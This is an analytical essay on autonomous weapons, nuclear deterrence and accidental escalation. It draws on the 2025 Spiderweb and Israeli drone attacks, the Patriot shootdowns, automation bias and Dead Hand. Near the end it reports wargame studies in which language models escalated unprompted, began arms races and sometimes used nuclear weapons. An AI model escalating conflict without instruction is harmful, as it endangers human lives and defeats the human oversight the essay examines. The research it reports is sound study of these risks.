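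An attacker can't find out by practising whether a surprise attack would work. Tests against single vehicles or models can reveal some errors, but a full rehearsal against another country's real launchers and submarines would look like the start of the war. Lalwani asked what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would probably doubt the report, and that doubt is probably the best protection these forces have.

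An attacker might not need to destroy every nuclear weapon, though, if it could stop the surviving ones from being effective. Missile defences that would fail against hundreds of missiles have a better chance against two or three. Cutting communications could delay a launch but might not prevent it. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander is to open if he or she concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate.

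AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. That would require large advances in several fields at once and a rival that fails to keep up. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, but acknowledge that a very sudden jump in AI might prove them wrong.

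### Preemptive wars are rare

The historical record is another reason for doubt. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that preemptive wars almost never happen. Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he counted only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He found that these wars had other motives too. Preemptive wars are rare partly because whoever shoots first may look like the aggressor. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew an attack was coming but refused to strike first, partly because she feared losing American support.

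*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure. It estimates that 29 per cent of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars were preemptive or preventive, with a higher share after 1945 than in the nineteenth century. But this estimate also counts preventive wars, which states start because they expect a rival to grow stronger over the years, not because they expect an attack within days. It therefore doesn't contradict Reiter.

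Reiter's count is good evidence that fear of surprise seldom causes war by itself. It is weaker evidence about the future, because most of those wars began when a large attack took weeks to prepare and was rarely likely to disarm the other side. Such wars may also be rare partly because states take precautions. The United States and the Soviet Union spent vast sums on submarines, silos and warning systems because they feared a first strike. Even if these wars are rare, they can be very destructive, since Reiter's list includes the First World War. And a state that could attack anonymously would have less reason to fear the blame that held Meir back.

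### Could autonomous defences help?

The same technology can protect the forces that an attacker wants to destroy. Interceptor drones could guard airfields and launchers, and underwater sensors could help Russia and China protect submarines that patrol close to home. Horowitz adds that faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think, and that uncrewed bombers or submarines could stay on patrol for months, out of reach of an attack on their bases. He also notes that most states would hesitate to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

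A defence of this kind doesn't have to be perfect. Schelling observed that a defence with a 50-50 chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would be little comfort, but one that saved a good part of the bomber force might be enough to deter the attack. A defence that forces an attacker to triple the size of its raid also makes the raid harder to hide.

But some defences can also support a first strike. Interceptors around a few missile bases protect the means of retaliation, while a defence of the whole country might let its owner attack first and then shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived. Schelling drew a similar distinction between offensive weapons. Weapons that seek out missiles and bombers give their owner a reason to strike first because they could prevent retaliation, while weapons that can hurt only people do not, however horrible they are.

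For an autonomous weapon, that difference may lie in a target profile that outsiders can't see. The same drone could guard a border against tanks or hunt mobile launchers, and a rival would have to guess which. Ellison and colleagues warn that a state may read such technologies as preparation for a first strike, whatever their owner intends. According to the *Introduction*, the frightened state might respond by planning to launch its missiles on warning, before an attack arrives, or by letting officers in the field decide to use them. Either step would make its forces harder to disarm, but would also make accidental war more likely.

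To succeed, a surprise attack needs to destroy a much smaller share of conventional forces than of nuclear forces. Destroying 60 of a neighbour's 100 combat aircraft on the ground could decide a conventional war, but it would be a disastrous failure if the other 40 carried nuclear weapons. Conventional targets are also often easier to destroy, because aircraft parked in the open are easy to find and take little explosive to wreck. Autonomous weapons are therefore likely to make a first strike on conventional forces tempting long before they make one on nuclear forces possible.

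## What have recent surprise drone attacks shown?

In June 2025, Ukraine and Israel each attacked an enemy with drones they had hidden inside its territory. Ukraine struck Russian bombers on 1 June, and Israel struck Iranian air defences and missile launchers on 13 June. Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than three years, and Iran and Israel had exchanged fire twice in 2024, so both victims knew they had an enemy but were surprised by where the attack came from. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how well such an attack can work than of whether fear of one would start a war.

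### Operation Spiderweb

The Ukrainian operation, called Spiderweb, took 18 months to prepare. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and hid them in wooden containers, according to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) by Janes, a defence intelligence company. By Ukraine's official count, trucks took 117 drones to places near five air bases, where the containers' roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said his people had run the operation from an office near a regional headquarters of the FSB, Russia's security service.

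These small first-person-view drones could not have reached the bases from Ukraine. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is nearly 4,300 kilometres away. TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* points out that most air defences face outward, so smuggling the drones in put them within range and behind many of the defences that might have stopped them.

The attack failed at Ukrainka, a bomber base in the Far East, because the munitions meant for it exploded on the way. That single accident spared every aircraft on the base.

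Russia had also left its bombers easy to hit. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, explains that the heavy bombers need very long runways and that only four airfields could house them permanently. After Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked one of the main bases, Engels, commanders moved some bombers to Belaya and Olenya, where they were parked close together in the open when Spiderweb struck. The defence minister had promised shelters in July 2024. A few days before the attack, officials showed him a model of one, a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone.

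Starchak blames inertia for leaving the bombers in view of satellites. Russian planners had assumed that nobody would attack nuclear bombers, because the attacker would risk a nuclear response. If Starchak is right, confidence in deterrence was one reason the bombers had no other protection. Some people on social media blamed New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces until February 2026, but Pavel Podvig, who directs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, told Meduza that the treaty allowed hangars.

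### How much Spiderweb destroyed

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. A senior NATO official put the number hit at 40 and the number destroyed at 10 to 13, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage showed up to 23.

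Janes compared the footage with satellite images from before and after the attack and found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The destroyed aircraft were seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport plane. This is probably the most reliable estimate, since it lists the aircraft by type and counts the doubtful cases separately. The number of hits could still be higher, because satellite images may not show damage from a small explosive charge.

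By Janes' count, Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft it destroyed. An analyst quoted in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* compared a $500 drone with a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. That comparison leaves out the drones that missed, the trucks, the agents and 18 months of work, but the exchange still strongly favoured Ukraine. Russia no longer makes either type of bomber that was hit. Starchak cites a *Financial Times* estimate that the drones destroyed or damaged about 20 per cent of Russia's operational long-range aircraft.

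The damage to Russia's nuclear forces was much smaller. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* reports that the Federation of American Scientists had estimated, with "significant uncertainty", that 52 Tu-95MS bombers were in service. On that estimate, Russia lost about 13 per cent of its Tu-95MS fleet. But strategic bombers made up only 12 to 13 per cent of its nuclear weapons carriers, which also include missiles on land and in submarines. Spiderweb therefore destroyed between 1 and 2 per cent of all the carriers, far too few for a disarming strike.

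### Pilots, with software in reserve

Ukraine released footage of the drones' control screens. From this, Janes concluded that the drones could fly to preset points by themselves and send data to distant pilots over mobile phone networks. The pilots, who may have been in Ukraine, then probably took over and steered each drone into a particular aircraft. Podvig also understood that the pilots had picked the targets.

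Software had a larger role when the link failed. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". The warhead then went off automatically when the drone reached "a specifically designated target". That sounds like last-mile autonomy, or something close to it. The SBU didn't say how many drones did this, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage they caused.

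Autonomy may have made the attack more reliable, but it would have been just as unexpected without AI, because the surprise came from launching the drones out of trucks.

The next attacker may rely more on software. Spiderweb's pilots flew their drones over Russia's phone network, and a government that expects a similar attack can jam or switch off mobile service around its bases. This would stop drones piloted over that network, but not drones that find their own targets.

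### Why Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons

Russia's defence ministry said it had repelled the attacks in three regions, but admitted that several aircraft had caught fire. Vladimir Putin then told Donald Trump that he would have to respond, and Moscow said military options were "on the table", according to the BBC's *Putin will seek revenge for Ukraine drone attack, warns Trump*. A week after Spiderweb, American officials still expected a larger, "vicious and unrelenting" retaliation, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider's Web yet to come* (2025).

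Russia was already bombing Ukraine so heavily that it is hard to say which of the later air raids were retaliation. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* notes that Russia launched 472 drones, its largest wave up to then, the night before Spiderweb. In any case, Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

Seven months earlier, Putin had approved a new nuclear doctrine. Under the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The 2020 version set a higher bar, requiring a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

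The doctrine also lists conditions that make nuclear use possible, and two of them come close to describing Spiderweb. One is an attack on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Spiderweb hit nuclear-capable bombers but left Russia fully able to retaliate with its missiles. The other is reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing Russia's border. Spiderweb's drones took off inside Russia, so this condition, read literally, does not cover them. Even when a condition is clearly met, the doctrine leaves the decision to the president.

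Podvig told Meduza that the attack did not threaten Russia's sovereignty or its ability to strike back, because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. Starchak adds that Russia had made its strategic bombers legitimate targets in a conventional war by using them as conventional weapons to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine.

The evidence is mixed on whether Ukraine also showed restraint in choosing its targets. Podvig observed that it seemed to have spared the Tu-160, a bomber that Russia reportedly had not used against Ukraine. But the Arms Control Association reports that Ukraine claimed to have attacked Tu-160s too, although no image shows that it destroyed one. Ukraine also tried and failed to attack Ukrainka, one of Russia's most important bomber bases.

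Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that analysts exaggerate the danger that conventional attacks on nuclear forces will lead to nuclear war, though he makes an exception for attacks that could destroy a large part of an arsenal. Spiderweb supports his argument, but a country's response to losing one or two per cent of its carriers gives little evidence of how it would respond to losing 20 per cent. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Kyiv might wrongly conclude that it could also attack missile bases or submarine facilities without crossing Russia's threshold.

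Ukraine had tested that threshold before, in May 2024, when it launched drones at radars that warn Russia of a nuclear attack. These radars arguably matter more to retaliation than a few bombers do. Podvig suspects that the United States hinted at some point that Ukraine should be careful with certain targets. If so, Ukraine's quiet restraint helped prevent escalation, and another attacker might not show the same restraint.

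*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats Spiderweb as a failure of deterrence, because Russia had long warned that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, and Ukraine attacked anyway. This is compatible with Massa's view. Russia did not carry out its threat, probably because a nuclear war would have been far out of proportion to the loss of a dozen aircraft. Nuclear weapons may still deter attacks that threaten a country's survival while doing little to protect individual bombers.

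Russia knew whom to blame because Ukraine claimed the attack at once. Starchak asks how a victim would identify the organiser of an attack that nobody claimed. Identification would be hardest if drones came out of a truck beside an American or Chinese bomber base in peacetime.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, planned its part of the June 2025 attack on Iran for more than a year, according to ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials who spoke to the news outlet ProPublica. Truck drivers who did not know what they were carrying brought tons of weapon parts into Iran. *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that the parts were for hundreds of quadcopters. The number of drones Israel launched is less clear.

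At 3 a.m. on 13 June, about 70 commandos fired drones and missiles at Iranian air-defence batteries and ballistic missile launchers. More than 200 Israeli aircraft joined the opening attack and struck over 100 targets. A second group of commandos attacked the next day. In Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*, an Israeli security source described a drone base near Tehran and other weapons hidden in vehicles.

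CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*, by Benjamin Jensen, calls these drones swarms and counts them among "small, autonomous systems", but ProPublica's account gives little support for either description. Teams of people attacked targets from a list the air force had drawn up, and stayed in touch with planners in Israel who could change the plan. The drones may have had some guidance software, but there is no public evidence that they selected targets or coordinated with one another.

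Israel also put people in danger by recruiting Iranians and citizens of other countries, who faced execution if Iran caught them. Because the people at greatest risk were not Israelis, Israeli leaders had some of the political distance that autonomous weapons might offer.

The Mossad had used software more directly in 2020, when it killed a leading Iranian physicist with a roadside machine gun. Facial recognition helped direct the gun, but ProPublica describes the gun as remotely operated, so it was apparently not autonomous either.

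A senior Israeli intelligence official claimed the commandos had destroyed every anti-aircraft battery assigned to them. Iranian media said the commandos had missed their targets and fled without their equipment. No independent count comparable to Janes' work on Spiderweb has resolved the disagreement.

Israeli officials also credit the commandos with helping the air force to bomb Iran for 11 days without losing a plane. But Israeli airstrikes in 2024 had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence. *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), by FPRI, an American research institute, calls the campaign the most complex and ambitious air offensive in Israel's history, so the hidden drones were a small part of a large operation.

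Even that operation did not disarm Iran. The Israeli officials said it destroyed around half of Iran's 3,000 ballistic missiles and 80 per cent of their launchers. Iran still fired barrages that killed 30 civilians, according to Israel. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, a small fraction of them would have been enough to destroy Israel.

Iran's first reaction does not fit the theory of first strikes well. A government that fears for its launchers should want to fire its missiles early. Israeli analysts believe Iran instead delayed its missiles because a commando team had hit one launcher and it feared for the others. Another possible reason is that fewer people were left to organise a response, because Israel had lured senior commanders to a bunker with a fake message and killed 20 of them, including three chiefs of staff.

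Hidden drones reduce a defender's warning of the attack itself from hours or days to minutes, as Jensen argues. But both operations took more than a year to prepare, and a suspicious customs officer or an informer could have exposed them during that time, so a defender may still get a warning, though more likely from the police than from radar.

### Alleged plots in 2026

Russia claims to have received such a warning. On 13 July 2026 the FSB said it had foiled Ukrainian drone attacks on two air bases, Shagol in the Urals and Ukrainka, and detained the people responsible. Reuters' *Russia's FSB says it foiled Ukrainian attack on air bases* notes the resemblance to Spiderweb. According to HotNews.ro's *Rusia spune că ucrainenii au folosit baloane, remorci și drone*, the FSB said it had seized two control stations and 24 drones with Western-made AI modules. Tiền Phong's *Nga ngăn chặn chiến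 dịch tấn công 'quy mô chưa từng có'* reports that the FSB had announced the week before that it had seized 13 AI-equipped drones meant for an airfield in the Rostov region. It adds that Ukraine's military rarely comments on such claims.

The FSB is the only source for these claims, and it had a motive to stress where the drones came from, since Moscow was accusing Western governments of direct involvement in Ukrainian attacks. If its account is accurate, Ukraine tried to repeat Spiderweb with drones that could better withstand jamming. The account does not show that the drones would have selected their own targets. The FSB described AI that helped them navigate, and the control stations suggest that people would still have directed them.

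The United States and Israel opened their war against Iran on 28 February 2026 in a more traditional way. The Israeli air force sent up more aircraft than ever before, according to the IDF's *Iran-Israel War 2026* (2026). American forces fired precision weapons from air, land and sea and used American-made one-way attack drones for the first time, Aviation Week reports. Such drones do not need to be hidden in the target country or be able to choose targets, so using them does not make the attack comparable to Spiderweb.

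### Shelters, distant bases and new defences

Russia had started building aircraft shelters before Spiderweb. *Satellite Images Reveal Russia Building Aircraft Bunkers at 14 Air Bases*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, cites an analyst who dated the first work to autumn 2024. The Moscow Times' *Russia Builds Protective Bunkers at Airbases After Ukraine's 'Spider's Web' Drone Strikes* (2025) reports that by July 2025 satellite images of the Khalino base showed ten earth-covered bunkers, twelve uncovered concrete shelters and eight hangar-like structures. Russia has also begun building large shelters for the strategic bombers at Engels, which TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers* calls unprecedented for the Russian air force.

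Shelters probably improve stability more than any other response, because they protect bombers without helping their owner to strike first. A small drone that can wreck a bomber in the open may do little damage to one inside a concrete shelter. The main drawback of shelters is that a rival can no longer count the aircraft from space, which matters more now that New START has expired. Starchak had warned that Russia might rebuild its losses, or strengthen its missile forces to compensate, without anyone being able to check.

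Moving the bombers has been less convincing. Within days of the attack, Russia spread its Tu-160s among several bases, including Anadyr and Yelizovo in the Far East, according to UNITED24 Media. Russia also sent 11 Tu-22M3s and four Tu-95MSs to Ukrainka. Spiderweb had failed to reach that base, and the FSB says Ukraine tried to attack it again in 2026. Russia had earlier moved bombers to Belaya and Olenya, where Ukraine found them. Distance protects bombers well against missiles and aircraft but much less against drones brought in by truck, and few bases have the long runways that bombers need.

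Air defence is harder still, because drones launched inside a country can threaten almost any site in it. *Ukraine Situation Report* (Altman, 2026) describes how Russia told companies in August 2026 to buy their own air defences for critical facilities and threatened to take over those that had not. The United States faces the same problem on a larger scale, with 824 major domestic military sites by TechRadar's count. The general in charge of American bombers said in June 2025 that the air force already had counter-drone systems around its strategic bases. Massa wants more of these systems, as well as hardened shelters, and would keep some bombers in the air or at backup airfields during a crisis.

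These last two measures also carry a risk, because an opponent who sees nuclear bombers take off or scatter during a crisis may interpret this as preparation to attack. Shelters avoid this problem because they are in place before the crisis begins.

Strategists have also drawn offensive lessons from the two attacks. Massa suggests that drones might help the United States threaten China's growing nuclear forces without building as many nuclear weapons of its own. Jensen wants American special forces to experiment with covertly planting autonomous sensors and munitions to guide long-range strikes. If several governments follow this advice, a search that finds no hidden weapons will do little to reassure their rivals, because Russia and Iran did not find the hidden weapons in time.

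## Can the speed of autonomous weapons start or widen a war by accident?

Ukrainian and Israeli leaders chose to carry out the attacks of June 2025. Autonomous weapons might also start fights that no leader wanted, because they can open fire before anyone has time to ask whether a war has begun. If such a fight then grows without any leader choosing to widen it, the result is called inadvertent escalation.

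Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how the speed of autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. In their scenario, two rivals in a severe crisis send out drone swarms that come close to each other. Each side's software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may lose the chance to fire. One swarm then mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, or a sudden turn by the other side's drones for an attack. It fires, the other swarm fires back, and both are programmed to answer each new round of shots with more. The leaders may hear about the fighting only when it is well under way, and each may believe that the other side started it.

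Testing could not rule this out, because each government can test its own software but not against the rival's, which is secret. Altmann and Sauer accept that the sequence can occur only if both sides have autonomous weapons.

Michael Horowitz studied the same danger in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject, describes the two features he concentrates on. These weapons can operate faster than people, and they can leave people with less control over what happens in battle. The feared sequence requires both features. A very fast missile can't begin an exchange by itself if a person has to approve its launch. A land mine kills without anyone's approval, but it explodes once and does not react to what the enemy does next.

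A weapon could also start a fight while working as its makers intended. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* compares the single-use Harpy with a radar-hunting drone that can return to base. Nobody sends a Harpy on patrol, because launching one amounts to a decision to use force. But a government might well send the reusable drone to patrol a tense border, especially since no pilot would be at risk. If the drone finds a radar that fits its target profile and destroys it, nothing has malfunctioned, but the government meant only to patrol and may not have wanted a strike that day.

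Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that commanders can tell a human patrol to defend itself but not to start a war, and trust the soldiers to work out what that means on the spot. He is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

### The stock market crash of 2010

Scharre calls the feared result a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, automated trading helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. Prices had largely recovered about half an hour later.

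Altmann and Sauer give a simpler example from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same out-of-print biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the prices and worked out the rules. One seller's program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times the first one's price, perhaps because that seller didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one. Each rule made some sense by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round. At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $20 million after 52 rounds. The textbook reached $23.7 million before somebody stepped in.

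Stock markets have automatic "circuit breakers" that pause trading, but battlefields do not, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). During the 2010 crash, one such safeguard stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at the most extreme prices, whereas deaths in war cannot be undone. Regulators have since added more circuit breakers, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armed forces could build something similar. However, a government could make only its own weapons pause, not the enemy's.

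Market regulators also get more practice. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that small market crashes and interventions happened daily. Regulators can learn from these, but two hostile swarms might meet for the first time during a crisis.

In other ways, the comparison with the stock market exaggerates the danger. A computer can complete a trade in a few milliseconds, but a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs four minutes to reach a target ten kilometres away. Drones also run out of fuel and ammunition, and somebody has to decide whether to launch more. Speed therefore explains how a skirmish could start by accident much better than it explains how one could become a long war.

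Whether the skirmish spreads depends on how leaders react, and they may forgive the loss of machines fairly easily. None of Lin-Greenberg's four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. But if a swarm hits a ship and kills 200 sailors, or destroys the radars that would warn of a nuclear attack, the other government may not believe it was an accident.

Fear of fighting at machine speed could be dangerous even if no such skirmish happens. *Risky Business*, by the nuclear-risk nonprofit NTI, reports Horowitz's point that such speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that fear of a rapid conventional defeat could push a government towards the same risky steps as fear of a first strike, such as planning to launch its nuclear weapons on warning.

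### How rare mistakes add up

Even very reliable weapons can make a mistake if they have enough opportunities. Suppose that two rivals' forces have 200 ambiguous encounters a day for a month, or 6,000 in total, and that an autonomous weapon has a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly opening fire in each one. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent.

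If a person must approve each attack and catches nine out of ten errors, the chance of a wrongful attack falls to 1 in 100,000 per encounter, and the chance of at least one in the month falls to about 6 per cent.

| Share of errors the person catches | Chance of wrongful fire per encounter | Chance of at least one in 6,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 | 26% |
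| Nine in ten | 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable error rate for such encounters. They also give the chance of a wrongful attack, not of a war. If one wrongful attack in twenty led to war, the monthly risk of war would be about 3 per cent without the check and 0.3 per cent with it.

Shared software makes the assumption of independence as doubtful here as it was for a first strike on 100 launchers. CNAS points out that different people in the same situation often come to different conclusions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. A fleet of identical drones might all make the same one. Suppose a hidden flaw shows itself in only one crisis in a hundred but then causes 60 wrongful attacks. The average is still 0.6 wrongful attacks per crisis. The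 chance of any wrongful attack falls to 1 per cent, but 60 at once would look much more like the start of a war than one would.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have used weapons that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Scharre says they have seldom used the automatic modes in war, so there is little experience to learn from. Most of it comes from the Patriot, a highly automated American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles.

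During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017). On 23 March, a battery's computer classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly apparently wasn't working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

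On 2 April another battery's computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers in case they had to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit an F-18 and killed its pilot.

The first crew accepted the computer's mistake, and the second did not realise that it had allowed the computer to fire. Having a person present was not enough to prevent either attack.

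The Patriot cases also show how even a very unlikely error could cost lives when a system has many chances to make it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq had fired only nine ballistic missiles. With up to 60 Patriot units in the area, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

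These mistakes did not widen the war, because the victims were allies. The same error against a rival's aircraft during a crisis could have been much more dangerous. But even a terrible mistake does not always lead to escalation. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Iran's war with Iraq ended the following month, and Iran later took the United States to the International Court of Justice.

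The *Vincennes* shootdown also shows that automation is not the only source of error. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending, as an attacking plane might. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns partly to how the armed forces develop and buy software. It quotes a US Navy review of a later ship collision, which criticized designers' tendency to add automation without considering its effect on experienced operators. A crew may make more mistakes with a confusing display than with a simpler one, whether or not the weapon can fire by itself.

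### Automation bias

People sometimes trust a machine's advice more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes an experiment with pilots who said they would not believe an automatic report of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator, they believed it anyway, and they told the experimenters there had been other evidence when there was none.

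This weakens the human check in the calculation. If the supervisor catches half of the errors instead of nine in ten, the chance of at least one wrongful attack rises from 6 to 26 per cent. Reliable machines may make the problem worse, because a supervisor who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has little practice in recognising a wrong one.

Automation bias varies with experience. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz expects something similar as armies adopt a new system. They may trust it too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, before their trust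 begins to match its performance. Training can help, but a war might start while an army still trusts the system too much.

The best-known case of someone doubting a machine happened on the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He knew the satellites were new and might not work properly. He also thought an American attack with only five missiles made no sense, and ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50-50, but he reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

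Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so we can't be sure that he prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did. The case is better evidence of what makes a human check effective. Petrov had a second source of information, some idea of what a real attack would look like, and a good reason to distrust the satellites. If they had worked well for twenty years, he might have believed them. He also had minutes to decide, while the operator of a swarm might have less than a second.

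With so little time, people may only be able to watch and intervene after the first shots, and to intervene they have to understand what the system is doing. CNAS illustrates the difficulty with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Several faults and automatic safety measures followed one another within 13 seconds. A repair tag hid one warning light, and another light had failed. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Some of their actions in the meantime made things worse. An officer supervising a thousand drones might face the same confusion while an enemy tries to add to it.

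A computer's estimates can also reflect its users' prejudices. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mostly information that fitted their belief in American aggression. Its results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union put some nuclear forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise. If an estimate produced this way agrees with official opinion, an officer would be wrong to treat it as independent confirmation.

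Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that automation bias and the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation. But they also expect that automation, properly used, could make many nuclear operations more reliable, because tired and frightened people make mistakes too.

### What wargames can show

There is no publicly known case of two sides' autonomous weapons starting a war, so researchers have used games to explore how it might happen. In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. People played the governments and chose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also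 changed the systems' level of freedom to show resolve, which suggests that a government might accept a higher risk of accidents to impress its opponent.

This was a single game, and its designers decided how the imaginary weapons would behave, so it can't show how often real weapons would open fire by mistake. It is still useful evidence that intelligent people can fail to foresee what happens after they loosen control.

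Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and tested five of them. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The simulations started with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation without any conflict. All five models escalated in some way, often unpredictably, and most did so even from the neutral start. They tended to begin arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

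Another group, led by Max Lamparth, compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and the choices depended heavily on which model was used and what instructions it was given. When the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among players, the simulated players agreed far too easily.

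Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type intended for the battlefield. No model surrendered or gave in completely, however badly it was losing. In 86 per cent of the games, an accident made at least one action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

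These results are alarming for the use of language models to advise presidents, but they are weak evidence about autonomous weapons. A drone's software may have to tell a truck from a tractor, or a turn from an attack, but it does not normally have to predict whether a rival government will back down. Rivera's and Payne's models made strategic choices, while the danger in Altmann and Sauer's sequence comes from a false reading and a rule about how to respond.

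Simulated leaders may also be poor stand-ins for real ones. A model has no family to lose in a nuclear war and may respond differently because the crisis is fictional. The researchers decide which actions are available and how accidents happen. Newer models have replaced all of those that Payne tested, and they may behave differently. Still, the games show that models can escalate when nobody tells them to, so a government would be unwise to assume that a model will be cautious because it sounds cautious in conversation.

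### Machines that retaliate

With most autonomous weapons, a person decides to attack and the machine then selects the target. Automated retaliation is more like sending the radar-hunting drone on patrol, because people decide in advance what should trigger an attack and the machine determines whether that trigger has occurred.

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear launch during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, somebody first had to switch the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, so in this version a person still had to make the final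 decision. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

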